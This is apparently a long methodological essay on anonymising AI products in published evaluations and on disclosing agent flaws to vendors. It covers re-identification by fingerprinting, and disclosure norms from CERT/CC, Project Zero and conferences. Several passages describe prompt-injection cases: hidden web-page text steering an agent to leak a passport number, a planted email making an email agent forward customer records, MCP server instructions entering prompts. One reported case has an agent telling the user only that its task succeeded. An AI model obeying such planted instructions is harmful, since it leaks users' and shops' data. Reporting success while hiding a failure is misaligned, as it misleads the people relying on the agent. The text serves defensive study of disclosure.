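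The scribe study had this difficulty before anyone tried to repeat it. Fox and colleagues combined notes from June and August, so the figures for a single product may mix two versions.

Evaluators can learn something about this by repeating their test before they publish. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) benchmarked online shops on whether their websites let AI shopping agents in and state their terms clearly enough for an agent to decide on a purchase. When 21,120 automatic checks on 330 merchants' sites were repeated the next day, 323 of the checks (1.5%) gave a different answer. Only four of those switched between pass and fail, and most of the others had been undecided on the first day. A one-day gap can't show what a vendor will change over six months, but it gives readers an idea of how much results vary when little has changed.

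### How a matching result identifies a product

Suppose the group publishes its 100 tasks and whether Agent B passed or failed each one, but not the product's name or logs. An outsider thinks Agent B is one of three products, each equally likely. The outsider opens an account with one of them and runs 20 of the tasks.

Agents vary from run to run, so even the right product won't repeat every recorded result. Assume that it does so with probability 0.8, and that a wrong product matches the record with probability 0.5. Each match then multiplies the odds that this product is Agent B by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. Each mismatch multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If the outsider has picked the right product, the expected evidence from one task is

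0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19 nats

where a nat is the unit of evidence measured in natural logarithms. Twenty tasks give about 3.85 nats, and *e* to the power 3.85 is about 47. This corresponds to 16 matches and 4 mismatches, which are 47 times as probable if the product is Agent B as they are if it isn't. The outsider started with odds of 1 to 2, because two other products were equally likely. The odds are now 47 to 2, or about 96% confidence.

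Testing all three products would be more conclusive. A wrong product would typically match on only 10 tasks, compared with 16 for the right one. That difference would favour the right product over each of the others by about 4,000 to 1.

Multiplying the odds task by task assumes that, once the product is known, a match on one task doesn't make a match on another more or less likely. This may not hold for Agent B. If the 20 tasks are variations on five situations, such as a planted instruction or a refund request, they may provide little more evidence than five separate tasks. The odds would then be only about 2.6 to 2, or 57% confidence.

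The 0.5 may also be too low. Products often fail the same hard tasks, and a wrong product that shares most of Agent B's failures might match the record 70% of the time. In that case, the odds after 20 tasks would be about 1.7:2, or 46% confidence. Using all 100 tasks would raise it to about 87%.

The right product has about a 9% chance of matching on 13 tasks or fewer by chance, which would count slightly against it. The calculation also assumes that Agent B is one of the three suspected products.

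A replicator who knows the product's name would run the same tasks and take the 16 matches as support for the published results, while an outsider who trusts those results would take the matches as evidence of the name. Authors can't let people replicate the results without also letting them identify the product, because both involve comparing the record with a live product.

An unannounced update to the product hinders both outsiders trying to identify it and researchers trying to replicate the study. If the update lowers the right product's match rate from 0.8 to 0.6, even an outsider who allows for this can be only about 43% confident in the identification after 20 tasks. A replicator who gets different results can no longer tell whether the product changed or the original study was faulty.

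### Recognising a language model from its text

Full outputs reveal much more about a model's identity than a list of passes and fails, because language models have recognisable habits of wording and layout. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 answers from each model, using 10,000 to train a classifier and the other 1,000 to test it. The classifier correctly identified the model for 97.1% of the test answers, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

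The researchers then altered the answers to see which clues mattered, and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| What the classifier saw | Right model named |
|---|---|
| The full answer | 97.1% |
| The words in random order | 88.9% |
| Only the formatting, such as headings and lists | 73.1% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

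The word-order result shows that much of the signal comes from word choice. For example, ChatGPT often began with "certainly", while Claude tended to write "according to the text". But paraphrasing and translation made little difference even though they replace most of those words, so the models must also differ in what they include. To identify paraphrased text this way, an outsider would have to collect answers from each candidate model and paraphrase them too, which takes effort but no special access.

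*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested models from eight families with a much simpler classifier and found weaker recognition. The classifier was right for 81.4% of unaltered answers, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Paraphrasing the whole answer lowered its accuracy to 71.9%, and also removing the formatting, punctuation, capital letters and the opening and closing words lowered it to 55.9%.

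Their experiment also suggests that publishing the prompts makes the outputs easier to recognise. A classifier given only a numerical summary of each answer's meaning identified the model 66.0% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 83.8% when the researchers subtracted the average summary of all eight models' answers to the same prompt, leaving only what was distinctive about each. Anyone with the published prompts can collect the answers needed for this step from the candidate models.

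More recently, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, showed that an outsider may not need to train a classifier. They gave leading AI models a single story, news article or opinion piece and asked which model had written it, without a list of candidates or web access. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right lab for 98% of texts written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of texts from eight other labs.

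These methods are much better at recognising a model's family than its exact version. Sun and colleagues told apart four sizes of Qwen2.5 with 59.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 25%. In Modarres and colleagues' tests on pairs of Llama models, the classifier that combined all the text features scored between 61% and 72%, where guessing gives 50%.

For the same reason, updating a product may not restore its anonymity. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) still identified the source family in 74.27% of cases when both the type of text and the model version differed from those in training. An update to Agent B could therefore prevent an exact re-run but leave the agent's old logs recognisable.

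Recognising the model doesn't necessarily identify the product. Ten email agents may run on the same model with different instructions and templates from their vendors. According to *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of these methods, recognition from outputs is sensitive to the prompt, the surrounding system and the generation settings. A vendor's instructions might therefore hide the model's usual patterns, but a fixed template could make the product easier to identify.

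An outsider could also find out which model each suspect runs on. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* cites LLMmap, a tool that distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy from eight specially written exchanges. This method requires sending the model new questions, so it doesn't work on published logs, but anyone with an account can use it on a live product. If Agent B's text looks like Claude's and only one of the three suspects appears to run on Claude, that suspect is probably Agent B.

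Outsiders may also guess the wrong product. A classifier that Sun and colleagues trained without Grok attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. Desai's team found that their models usually mistook text by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude's. An outsider who compares Agent B's logs with output from three candidate products could confidently choose one of them when the group had tested a fourth. The vendor of the chosen product would then take the blame for another company's failures, and only the authors could correct the mistake.

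Releasing outputs under a label may also hide the product's name from the wrong people. A rival vendor has the skill and motive to work out which product is Agent B, but a small shop choosing an email agent probably has neither, even though it has more use for the name.

### Recognising an agent from its actions

Much of Agent B's raw output is actions rather than prose, such as opening a message, searching the customer database, drafting a reply and sending it. Agents have habits in how they act, too. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared how ten coding agents worked and attributed unseen logs to agents with 85.7% accuracy. Models behaved most similarly when they were from around the same time or were trained on one another's outputs.

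*Known By Their Actions* (2026) found something similar for agents that use a web browser. On four sets of tasks, its classifier identified the model behind an agent roughly ten times as often as guessing would. It was weaker at detecting that a log came from a model outside its training set, so here too an outsider could easily blame the wrong product.

Deleting names from the logs would not prevent this kind of recognition. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) describes a way to check which model is running inside a coding agent, using records of six test tasks. The method relies on features such as the order of actions and what happened after each one. It ignores model and company names, login details, response times and raw file paths, so an evaluator could remove all of these and still leave its evidence intact.

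### Clues outside the outputs

Authors can also reveal a product through ordinary details of method. Fox and colleagues report that Scribe A accepted transcripts through an API and wrote notes from two templates, which rules out any product that accepts only audio. Web logs may contain even more technical detail. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) fingerprints web agents by how they set up an encrypted connection, what their page requests look like and how they interact with the page.

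Readers can compare dates with a vendor's public announcements. If Agent B's replies change style on 14 May and only one vendor released an update that day, that is strong evidence that Agent B is that vendor's product.

Prices can also reveal the product when a paper gives both the total cost and the amount of text processed, because readers can look up what each vendor charges. Those charges can differ widely. Desai and colleagues report costs per 1,000 documents of $27 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 for Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector of AI text.

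Even a short excerpt can identify a product by its format, such as a standard disclaimer or an unusual order of headings. Missing items can also identify a product, but this is easier to overlook. If the results leave out every task that mentions medicine, readers may look for a vendor whose filter blocks medical topics. Gaps in a release can also point to a vendor's terms, which is why the scribe study withheld all the notes.

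These clues can identify a product together even if none of them does so alone. Suppose 30 email agents are on sale. If ten have an API, five of those ten write dates in the American style, and one of those five charges the price that the paper implies, only that one fits all three clues.

### What each remedy costs the reader

Authors can make a product harder to identify in several ways, and most of them take something from the reader.

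| Remedy | What the reader loses | How someone might still identify the product |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled figures | Each product's rate and its particular failures | A tested vendor subtracts its own result |
| New labels in every table | The connection between one product's results | Matching totals link the tables |
| Paraphrased excerpts | The exact wording | The content and some habits remain |
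| Verdicts with file hashes | The outputs themselves | Re-running public tasks |
| Access for vetted researchers | The chance to check personally | Someone with access leaks the name |

Pooling hides the information a buyer most needs. The scribe study's overall rate of 31.3% covers products with rates from 21.3% to 42.3%. In a small study, pooling also gives vendors limited protection from competitors. If three agents fail 20, 30 and 40 of 100 tasks, the pooled rate is 30%. A vendor that recognises its own 20 failures can calculate that its two rivals average 35 failures. With only two products in the study, it could calculate its rival's exact rate.

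Authors who withhold product names can recover some of the lost detail by grouping results by type of product. de Valois-Franklin and colleagues checked the home pages of 555 merchants' sites with two automated visitors that identified themselves as bots. Neither could read the page at 105 sites, or 18.9%. By sector, the share ranged from 8.0% of sports and venue sites to 42.9% of travel sites, though the travel figure is based on only 35 sites. This breakdown is more informative than the total alone, and it still doesn't identify any merchant.

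Pooled profiles may also be harder to recognise than individual answers. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* found that single responses identified the system that wrote them, while profiles built from many responses did not transfer. It studied only brand recommendations, so the result may not hold for medical notes or email.

Changing the products' labels between tables prevents readers from combining clues about them. A paper could call the products A, B and C where it describes how they work, and X, Y and Z, in a different order, where it gives their failure rates. Readers would then know that one product accepts transcripts and that one fails 21.3% of the time, but not that they are the same product. In the scribe study, this would have hidden the main reason to distrust the ranking, which is that the product with the lowest failure rate worked from transcripts instead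 of audio.

The method also fails easily. One scribe produced 282 notes and the others 141 and 142, so if any two tables included those totals, readers could match the labels in one to the labels in the other.

Paraphrasing an excerpt stops readers from finding the original with a search engine, but the classifier experiments suggest it does little to disguise the model. Paraphrasing can also remove evidence that readers need. If Agent B wrote "you may be able to get a refund" and the paper says the agent "offered a refund", readers can't tell whether the group was right to count the response as a failure.

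de Valois-Franklin and colleagues paraphrased their evidence when they examined four merchants in depth. The unnamed parties here are websites and not AI products, but the problem is the same. The researchers left out the names because each result rested on one observation and one rater, and they omitted or generalised any details that would identify a merchant. They describe the four as an airline, a resort, a subscription service that ships hardware, and a hotel belonging to a large brand.

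Readers would need the exact wording of the source pages to judge the researchers' verdict on the airline, but they have only a paraphrase. One page said that customers could cancel within 24 hours without penalty, while another said that part of the fare was not refundable. The rater, an AI assistant working under an author's direction, decided that the pages didn't settle the question of a refund. The researchers acknowledge that someone else could reasonably decide that the pages did settle it, for or against the refund.

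A later check in the same project suggests that such cases are common. The researchers used fixed rules to decide whether each of 330 other merchants' sites stated its terms clearly. An AI model then checked 192 of those decisions against the stored pages and agreed with 62% of them. It agreed with only 28% of the decisions that a site's terms conflicted. The researchers chose the 192 decisions by category, so the percentages don't describe the whole set, and no person has reviewed the disagreements. The check still shows how much a finding can depend on text that readers can't see. The researchers kept the excerpts, records and file hashes, but accept that leaving the four merchants unnamed limits independent replication.

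### Verdicts and file hashes

A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single character in the file changes the code, and nobody can normally work back from the code to the file. Authors can therefore publish hashes to show which files they used without publishing the files.

*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* does this for the code it tested, though not to preserve anonymity. The paper names its sources, and the original code is public elsewhere, so readers can download it and check it against the hashes. They can redraw nearly every figure from the released records alone. Some of the other reports also need raw files, which readers have to recreate by running the experiments or downloading the original software.

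The same kind of release would be much less useful for an unnamed product. If the Agent B group published hashes of its 100 logs, nobody outside the group would have logs to compare with them. Running the agent again wouldn't help, because one different word gives a completely different hash. If the group later showed the logs to an auditor, the auditor could use the hashes to confirm that nobody had altered the logs since publication.

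The group could commit to the product's name in the same way and reveal it later. It would have to add a long random string to the name before computing the hash. Otherwise anyone could hash the names of all the email agents on sale and see which one matched. Very short outputs, such as "refund approved", can be guessed in the same way.

Hashes don't hide the product's name if readers can work it out from the verdicts. The outsider who reached 96% confidence used only passes and fails, so a list of verdicts on public tasks may be enough to identify Agent B. The group could keep the tasks secret, but then nobody could apply the instrument to other products. It could also publish the verdicts in random order without task labels, but readers would learn little more than the total.

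### Access for vetted researchers

The group could instead show everything to a few outside researchers under a confidentiality agreement. The researchers could recompute the 30 failures from the logs, re-run the tasks on the product and publish whether they agreed. In the scribe study, the outside clinician did this on a very small scale, judging 16 items with the full notes in view.

Sharing outputs with selected researchers who promise to keep them private is the only remedy that allows a full check while keeping the product's name from the public. Other readers still have to trust the checkers, so it matters who chooses them. A research group that invites only its friends will learn little, and a vendor with a say in the choice could exclude its critics. The vendor's terms may also forbid sharing outputs with anyone, even in confidence.

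Vetted access gives a buyer more confidence in the 30% figure, but the buyer still doesn't know which product it describes, so the study is no more useful for choosing an email agent.

### The Canadian guidance on specifying the product

Results that don't name the product fall short of the minimum set in ISED's post for the network of government testers. The post asks all evaluators to state the purpose of the test, the method, the model or system tested with its settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. The settings include the version, the temperature (which controls how much a model's answers vary) and any instructions given to the model. Readers should be able to repeat the evaluation or judge how it relates to their own use.

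An evaluator can't easily follow this advice and keep the product anonymous. A full list of settings may identify Agent B as surely as its name would, but each setting the group leaves out makes the result harder to interpret. Readers also can't check for conflicts of interest involving a vendor they can't identify.

ISED accepts that evaluators should withhold datasets with dangerous content, attack methods that could help malicious users, and test questions that developers might train on. All three reasons concern the test, not the reputation of the company whose product was tested. The post offers advice rather than a rule, and it doesn't discuss unnamed results directly. It also offers no solution for a group whose contract with the vendor forbids publishing the name.

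More helpfully, ISED distinguishes what evaluators tell the public from what they give to developers and to trusted bodies such as governments and independent overseers. It proposes this for sensitive technical information, but a group that can't name a product publicly could do the same with the name where its contract allows. The Agent B group might publish its instrument and hashes, and give the product's name, settings and logs to a government institute.

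The institute would have to act quickly. If it opened the files two years later, it could still recompute the 30 failures from the logs, but the vendor would probably have replaced the version that produced them.

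## Which agent failures should go to the vendor first

The Agent B group could give all its files to a government institute without telling the only company that can fix the product. Whether to tell the vendor before the public depends on the kind of failure. Software security has established ways to handle vulnerabilities, but most of Agent B's 30 failures involve no attacker.

### How software security handles a vulnerability

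CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which the vendor confirms a privately reported vulnerability, decides how urgent it is and prepares a fix. The parties then publish, and users install the fix. If the vendor doesn't answer, or the vulnerability affects several companies, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can pass information between the parties. The report stays private at first because a public warning without a remedy can help attackers more than users.

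An international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), usually cited as 29147, covers how vendors should receive, acknowledge and check reports and publish advisories. It sets no general deadline. The identical US edition, INCITS/ISO/IEC (2019), makes a disclosure timeline an optional part of a vendor's policy. A revision began in October 2025. Its draft, ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability disclosure processes*, applies to "anyone who practices vulnerability disclosure", which would include researchers, but its requirements are still for vendors.

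The deadlines follow existing practice. According to CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy*, vendors and coordinators commonly acknowledge a report within 24 to 48 hours, and the normal wait before publication is 45 to 90 days. CERT/CC publishes after 45 days, whether or not a fix exists. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, it may publish sooner if attackers are using the vulnerability, or later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard. It tells vendors its publication plans in advance and publishes their statements even when they disagree with CERT/CC, which amounts to a right of reply.

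The best-known disclosure deadline is 90 days. It comes from Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software and last updated its policy page in July 2025.

| What happens after the report | When Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|
| The vendor releases a fix within 90 days | 30 days after the fix |
| The vendor commits to a fix within the next 14 days | By day 120 at the latest |
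| No fix is in sight | Day 90 |
| Attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability | After a 7-day deadline |
| The vendor says it won't fix the problem | Once the vendor has said so |

The extra 30 days give users time to install the fix. When a vendor declines to fix something, Project Zero treats it as an ordinary bug, which anyone may discuss in public. This discourages vendors from dismissing reports too easily.

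Google's researchers adopted the deadline after more than a decade of letting vendors set the timetable. Many fixes had taken over six months, and some never came. By 29 July 2025, Project Zero had reported 2,131 vulnerabilities under the 90-day rule and had disclosed only 95 before users had a fix. These are the team's own figures, and they can't show how fast vendors would have worked without a deadline. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of reports with no deadline. A small university group may not get the same speed from a vendor, even with the same limit.

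### Naming the vendor and withholding the details

Since July 2025, Project Zero has also followed a trial policy, announced by Willis (2025), of publishing some details early. Within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, it publishes the names of the vendor and product, the date of the report, and the date when the 90 days run out. It withholds technical details and attack code until the usual time. The main aim is to alert companies that build the affected code into their own products, because a fix doesn't protect users until it reaches their devices.

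On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed 44 unfixed vulnerabilities still within their deadline, 33 of them in Apple's products. Another six had passed the deadline without a fix, and five of those were in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

A paper on "Agent B" might print the email that made the agent forward customer records without naming the product. A shop that uses the product would have no reason to switch it off, but attackers could copy the email and send it to every shop they could find. A notice like Project Zero's instead names the vendor and withholds the details, so the shop would know that its vendor had an unfixed vulnerability, and attackers would still have to find it.

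CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* advises against such notices ("Don't tease") because a skilled person who knows that a product feature has a vulnerability can often find it. Willis replies that all moderately complex software has vulnerabilities, so hearing that one exists helps attackers little. Each may be right about a different kind of notice. An attacker learns almost nothing from "A vulnerability in Agent B", since anyone attacking an email agent would try planted instructions anyway, but "A vulnerability in how Agent B reads attachments" narrows the search a great deal.

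### From vulnerabilities to flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending these practices to flaws in general-purpose AI. Its 34 authors come from software security, machine learning, law, social science and policy. The paper calls for standard flaw reports, company programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaws and protect the researchers who submit them, and a better way to get reports to everyone affected.

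A rule that covers only vulnerabilities would miss harm that needs no attacker, such as bad mental health advice. Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* lists such advice among the harms that AI already causes. Companies that pay outsiders to find bugs in AI systems often accept only security problems. Longpre and Appel want them to accept safety and trustworthiness problems too.

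Under Longpre and colleagues' proposal, a flaw report identifies the system, gives the relevant times, describes the flaw and explains how to reproduce it. It also lists the policies that the flaw violates and includes tags to help the developer decide what to fix first. According to their conference slides, the details needed also depend on whether the flaw has already harmed someone and whether there is a malicious attacker.

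For flaws in a system's outputs, the report should also state how often the bad output appears. Suppose the group sends its planted email to Agent B 20 times, and the agent forwards customer records 6 times. That is a rate of 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 52%. If the failure were an invented refund, the vendor could use this rate to decide how urgently to fix it. A low rate is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If each email independently has a 30% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

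Reporting a flaw to only one vendor may also leave other products exposed. Similar AI systems often share flaws, and Longpre and Appel write that researchers who do report a flaw sometimes tell only one developer. If the group publishes the planted email as soon as Agent B's vendor has fixed the problem, it may give attackers a method that works against nine other email agents.

One proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass each report to the companies and agencies that need it, such as model developers, hosting services and app makers, and to the public after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the length of the delay and handle requests to extend it.

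Google Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. A centre that sent reports to dozens of companies would run the same risks. But Project Zero can usually go straight to whoever is responsible for the fix, whereas a flaw shared by ten email agents may need ten separate repairs. The centre could reduce the risks by giving full details only to companies that can repair something, and telling the rest only what they need to protect their users.

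### Four questions for an offline result

The group still has to decide which of its 30 failures should wait for the vendor. Four questions can help:

1. Can someone other than the user exploit the failure?
2. Does it occur in the product as sold, outside the test setup?
3. Is it a defect or documented behaviour?
4. Would publication raise the risk before a fix?

The case for secrecy depends mainly on whether someone could exploit the failure to harm someone else. An attacker who learns about a vulnerability can use it, but nobody gains an opportunity from learning that an agent sometimes adds up an invoice wrongly. Users who trick an agent into deleting their own files harm nobody else, but a customer who tricks a shop's agent into granting a refund harms the shop.

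A group that tests an agent offline also needs to check the product as sold. The test software may have let the agent send emails without approval, while the commercial product requires the shop to confirm each one. The forwarded records would then be partly caused by the test setup. The group can check this offline too, using an ordinary account, its own inbox and invented customers. If it can't, perhaps because the terms forbid it, it can tell the vendor what it found and what remains uncertain, since the vendor is better able than readers to settle the matter.

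Documented behaviour is already public, so researchers can usually describe it without waiting, and they can also argue that it is unsafe. They need to be more careful when they go beyond the documentation and show that an attacker can use the behaviour to cause harm.

The risk from publication depends on how much a paper adds to what attackers know and on what users can do with the same information. Google Project Zero argues that disclosing a few unfixed vulnerabilities has little short-term effect on attackers, because its typical report covers only one part of a working attack and the rest takes skill to build. That argument is much weaker for AI agents, because a planted instruction is ordinary text and the whole attack can be pasted into an email. Publication can also lower the risk, for example if shops learn that they should stop the agent from sending attachments until the vendor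 fixes the flaw.

Researchers should tell the vendor first, and allow time for a fix, when outsiders can exploit a failure in the product on sale and publishing it before the fix would help them. Researchers should still report other failures to the vendor, but they can publish those without waiting for a fix.

### A wrong date, a hidden instruction and a documented feature

The table applies the questions to three cases.

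| | Agent books the wrong date | Agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page | Client passes server text to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone else exploit it? | Normally no | Yes, anyone who can edit the page | Possibly, whoever controls the server |
| Does it occur in the product as sold? | Check with an ordinary account | Check with an ordinary account and a private page | Yes, according to code and documentation |
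| Defect or documented? | Defect | Defect | Documented, and recommended by the specification |
| Would publication raise the risk? | No | Yes, if it includes a working attack | Little, unless it comes with a working attack |
| What should researchers do? | Report it and publish without waiting | Tell the vendor and agree an embargo | Describe it, but give notice before calling a product exploitable |

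Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel for 5/11, meaning 5 November, and it books 11 May. Publishing this failure early helps other users, who can check their bookings, and doesn't help attackers. The group might still let the vendor comment before publication, in case the test page had an unclear date format, but a few days should be enough. If hotels could write their dates so as to trigger the mistake reliably and sell rooms that nobody can cancel, the flaw would be a vulnerability and should go to the vendor first.

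The hidden instruction is much closer to an ordinary software vulnerability. A travel site might contain text, invisible to people, that instructs the agent to send the user's passport number to a stranger. Publishing text that works on a particular product today can do harm, even though everyone in the field knows that such attacks exist. Researchers should first tell the vendor and any other vendor whose agent followed the instruction on the same page.

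Software disclosure deadlines need some adjustment for agents. Project Zero allows 30 days after a fix for users to install the update, but a vendor that runs its agent on its own servers can protect every customer at once. The vendor may also have no complete fix. It might block the exact sentence in the report and leave the agent open to a reworded version, so the group should test several versions before it accepts that the problem is fixed. If the vendor replies that hidden instructions are a known limitation and it plans no change, Project Zero would normally publish. That seems right for agents too, because users can then at least decide what to let the agent read.

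The third case, from Han's *Nothing Breaks* (2026), concerns clients for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools. The server that provides a tool can supply instructions, and some clients put this text into the model's prompt. Han names the clients and reports how each handles the text, based on their published code and documentation, but he did not run his attack through them.

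In the paper's ethics section, Han argues that reporting this behaviour isn't vulnerability disclosure, because the protocol's specification recommends it. He promises to notify a product's maintainers and observe a disclosure period before claiming that the product is exploitable. He has already begun to notify one client's maintainers. They treat the server's text as a possible route for attacks, but their filter covers a narrower range of attacks than he considers. That gap looks like a defect by their own standard, so it makes sense to tell them first.

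The distinction is useful, but it depends on what the author claims, and attackers can use the attack without that claim. Han also releases his attack texts so that others can verify the main result, and a reader could try one on a client from the paper. Han replies that the attack is just a plausible note about compatibility, which anyone could write without his help. That is a fair answer for this attack, but it addresses the added risk from publication and would be equally fair if the behaviour were an undocumented defect.

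A specification can also recommend something unsafe. Notifying one client at a time will then achieve little, so the report should also go to the people who maintain the specification. They may need longer than 90 days, which is why CERT/CC extends its deadline when a repair requires changing a standard.

### Whether leaving out the names removes the duty

Researchers might think they don't have to notify vendors if they tested offline and their paper leaves out the names, because the test harmed nobody and an attacker can't target "Agent B" without knowing which product it is.

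Researchers don't need to wait before publishing the wrong hotel date, because nobody could exploit the mistake even if the paper named the product. Similarly, Fox and colleagues had no security reason to delay their results on AI scribes, although they could have privately told each vendor which failures were its own.

Withholding product names gives little protection when the paper includes a working attack. Suppose it prints the email used in the attack and reports that three of the ten email agents on sale obeyed it. An attacker who tries the products in random order will need an average of (10 + 1)/(3 + 1), or 2.75, attempts to find one that works. The missing names delay the attacker by perhaps an afternoon. An attacker who doesn't care which shops are harmed can skip the testing and send the email to all of them.

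Private notice to vendors matters more when a paper doesn't name their products. A vendor that sees its product named learns about the problem by the day of publication. If the paper mentions only Agents A, B and C, each of the three vendors can assume that it describes somebody else's product and miss the problem in its own.

A research group has less reason to embargo its paper if it withholds the attack text. A paper that reports only that three agents sometimes leaked records gives attackers little new information, so the group could publish it at once. The group should still tell the three vendors how the attack worked, because their customers are using the vulnerable products.

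Researchers may have reason to stay silent, because the vendor could use the report to identify and close their account, especially if the vendor offers no safe harbour. They can instead ask a coordinator to pass on the report. One coordinator, CERT/CC, leaves out the reporter's name on request, though it doesn't accept every case. Longpre and Appel want AI companies to accept anonymous reports directly and let reporters answer questions anonymously.

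### What the conferences require

NeurIPS has the most direct rule of the three conference organisations considered here. Under its code of ethics, which is also in the 2026 handbook, authors who expose a security vulnerability should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. Ethics reviewers usually see a paper only if someone raises a concern during the main review. NeurIPS (2026) describes their work as neither disciplinary nor punitive, but the conference can reject a paper that violates the code.

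The rule doesn't cover the invented refund, which isn't a security vulnerability. It gives the owner's procedure too much weight in the case of the forwarded records, because a vendor could write a procedure that forbids publication altogether. An owner may also have no procedure. Under the code, authors should also provide enough information for others to reproduce their results, which is hard to do for a product they won't name.

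The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs conferences on language technology, has a publication ethics policy that aims to make publication fair and prevent harm. When ACL announced the policy, the examples it gave were plagiarism, reviews written with language models, and what content is suitable for a paper. They did not include notifying vendors. Authors who submit through ACL Rolling Review, its reviewing service, must also comply with a separate ACL code of ethics.

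Clearer rules might help in this field. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) examined recent papers on the security of language technology and found "alarming gaps" in how they dealt with responsible disclosure and limiting harm.

USENIX Security, a computer security conference, requires authors to consider vendors whether or not they name them. Its 2026 rule covers everyone the research might affect, including companies and society at large, as quoted in the university lecture *Ethics in Security and Privacy 2* (Li, 2026). Authors must describe the effects of both the experiments and publication. The Agent B group would therefore have to do more than state that its test was offline. It would have to explain how publication might affect the vendor and the shops whose customer records are at risk.

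USENIX Security also wants authors to share their data and code, and papers that don't comply with its *Ethics and open science policy* face immediate rejection. Under the 2026 call for papers, reviewers must have access to these materials during review, and authors who can't provide them must address this in an appendix. The Agent B group's materials would include the planted email, so the group might have to show reviewers a working attack before the vendor had fixed the product.

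## Notice, embargo and staged release in agent evaluations

In their rules, conferences tell researchers to consider vendors, but mostly let the researchers decide whom to notify, how long to wait and what to withhold in the meantime. These decisions differed across four evaluations of AI agents from September to November 2026.

Two of the four studies tested how well agents resist attacks. *Voluntary Servitude* covers browser agents, while Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, tested models that can use tools such as email and a database. In the other two, the agents did the attacking. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MOBILECYBENCH*, had five coding agents look for flaws in 13 Android apps. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, had agents attack and repair software in five private test environments. Some of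 that software had real flaws that nobody had fixed. These two studies therefore involve both AI products and the software in which flaws turned up.

| Study | Whom did the researchers tell? | When? | What did they hold back? | Did they name the products? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Voluntary Servitude* | Providers of every model, four browser-agent vendors, two makers of attack detectors | Before releasing any materials, with 90 days from each notice | Full attack texts, templates and test pages | Yes |
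| Shaw | No notice mentioned | No notice mentioned | Attack tasks and results for each task | Models yes, a criticised benchmark no |
| Zhang and colleagues | The maintainers of each affected app | No dates or common deadline | Full exploits, run logs, details of flaws not yet public | AI agents and apps yes |
| Heldt and colleagues | Private disclosure, recipients not listed | While flaws were still unfixed | Target code, instructions, repairs and agent logs | AI systems yes, target software no |

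### A date, a fix or a publication

All of these researchers named the AI systems they tested and tried to limit the danger by withholding materials. They set different conditions for releasing the rest.

The embargo in *Voluntary Servitude* lasts 90 days from each notice, or longer where a vendor is working on a fix. It covers the full attack materials but not the product names, the results or shortened examples of the attack texts, which the researchers published before it ended. Google Project Zero also names products early, but it withholds all technical details and gives the date of each report. *Voluntary Servitude* gives no dates, so outsiders can't tell when the 90 days run out or which vendors have had extra time.

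The researchers immediately published a defensive instruction that vendors can add to an agent, and sent it with every notice. Vendors can therefore start protecting customers before the embargo ends. Even after it ends, the researchers will share the full materials only on request and for research use.

Zhang and colleagues wait for fixes instead. They reported 23 new vulnerabilities to the apps' maintainers, who have fixed seven and acknowledged another five. Six now have CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities. The researchers describe only flaws that are already public, and will release test versions of the others as fixes come out. This suits volunteer projects that need more than 90 days to fix a flaw, but a flaw that nobody fixes could stay secret indefinitely. Their results also list how many flaws agents found in each named app, even for apps with no public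 flaw yet. This gives users some warning, but it also shows attackers which apps are worth examining.

Agents may make any deadline harder for maintainers to meet. According to Zhang and colleagues, platforms that pay for vulnerability reports have seen submissions more than double since early 2026, and some programmes have stopped paying. A 90-day period leaves little time for a fix if the report waits 80 days for review. The researchers suggest that maintainers write automatic checks for what their app must never allow, then run each reported exploit against them. They released 495 such checks, which took about 30 hours of work per app.

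Shaw released the test software first and will release the attack tasks and detailed results once the archival version of the paper is public. That date depends on a publisher, not on whether a vendor has fixed anything. There is little need for an embargo here, because only one of 43 attacks succeeded against the strongest model without added defences. But the agent's developer would probably want to know that, in that case, the agent told the user only that the ordinary task had succeeded. Reporting this privately would have taken Shaw very little effort.

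### Labels for software and for a benchmark

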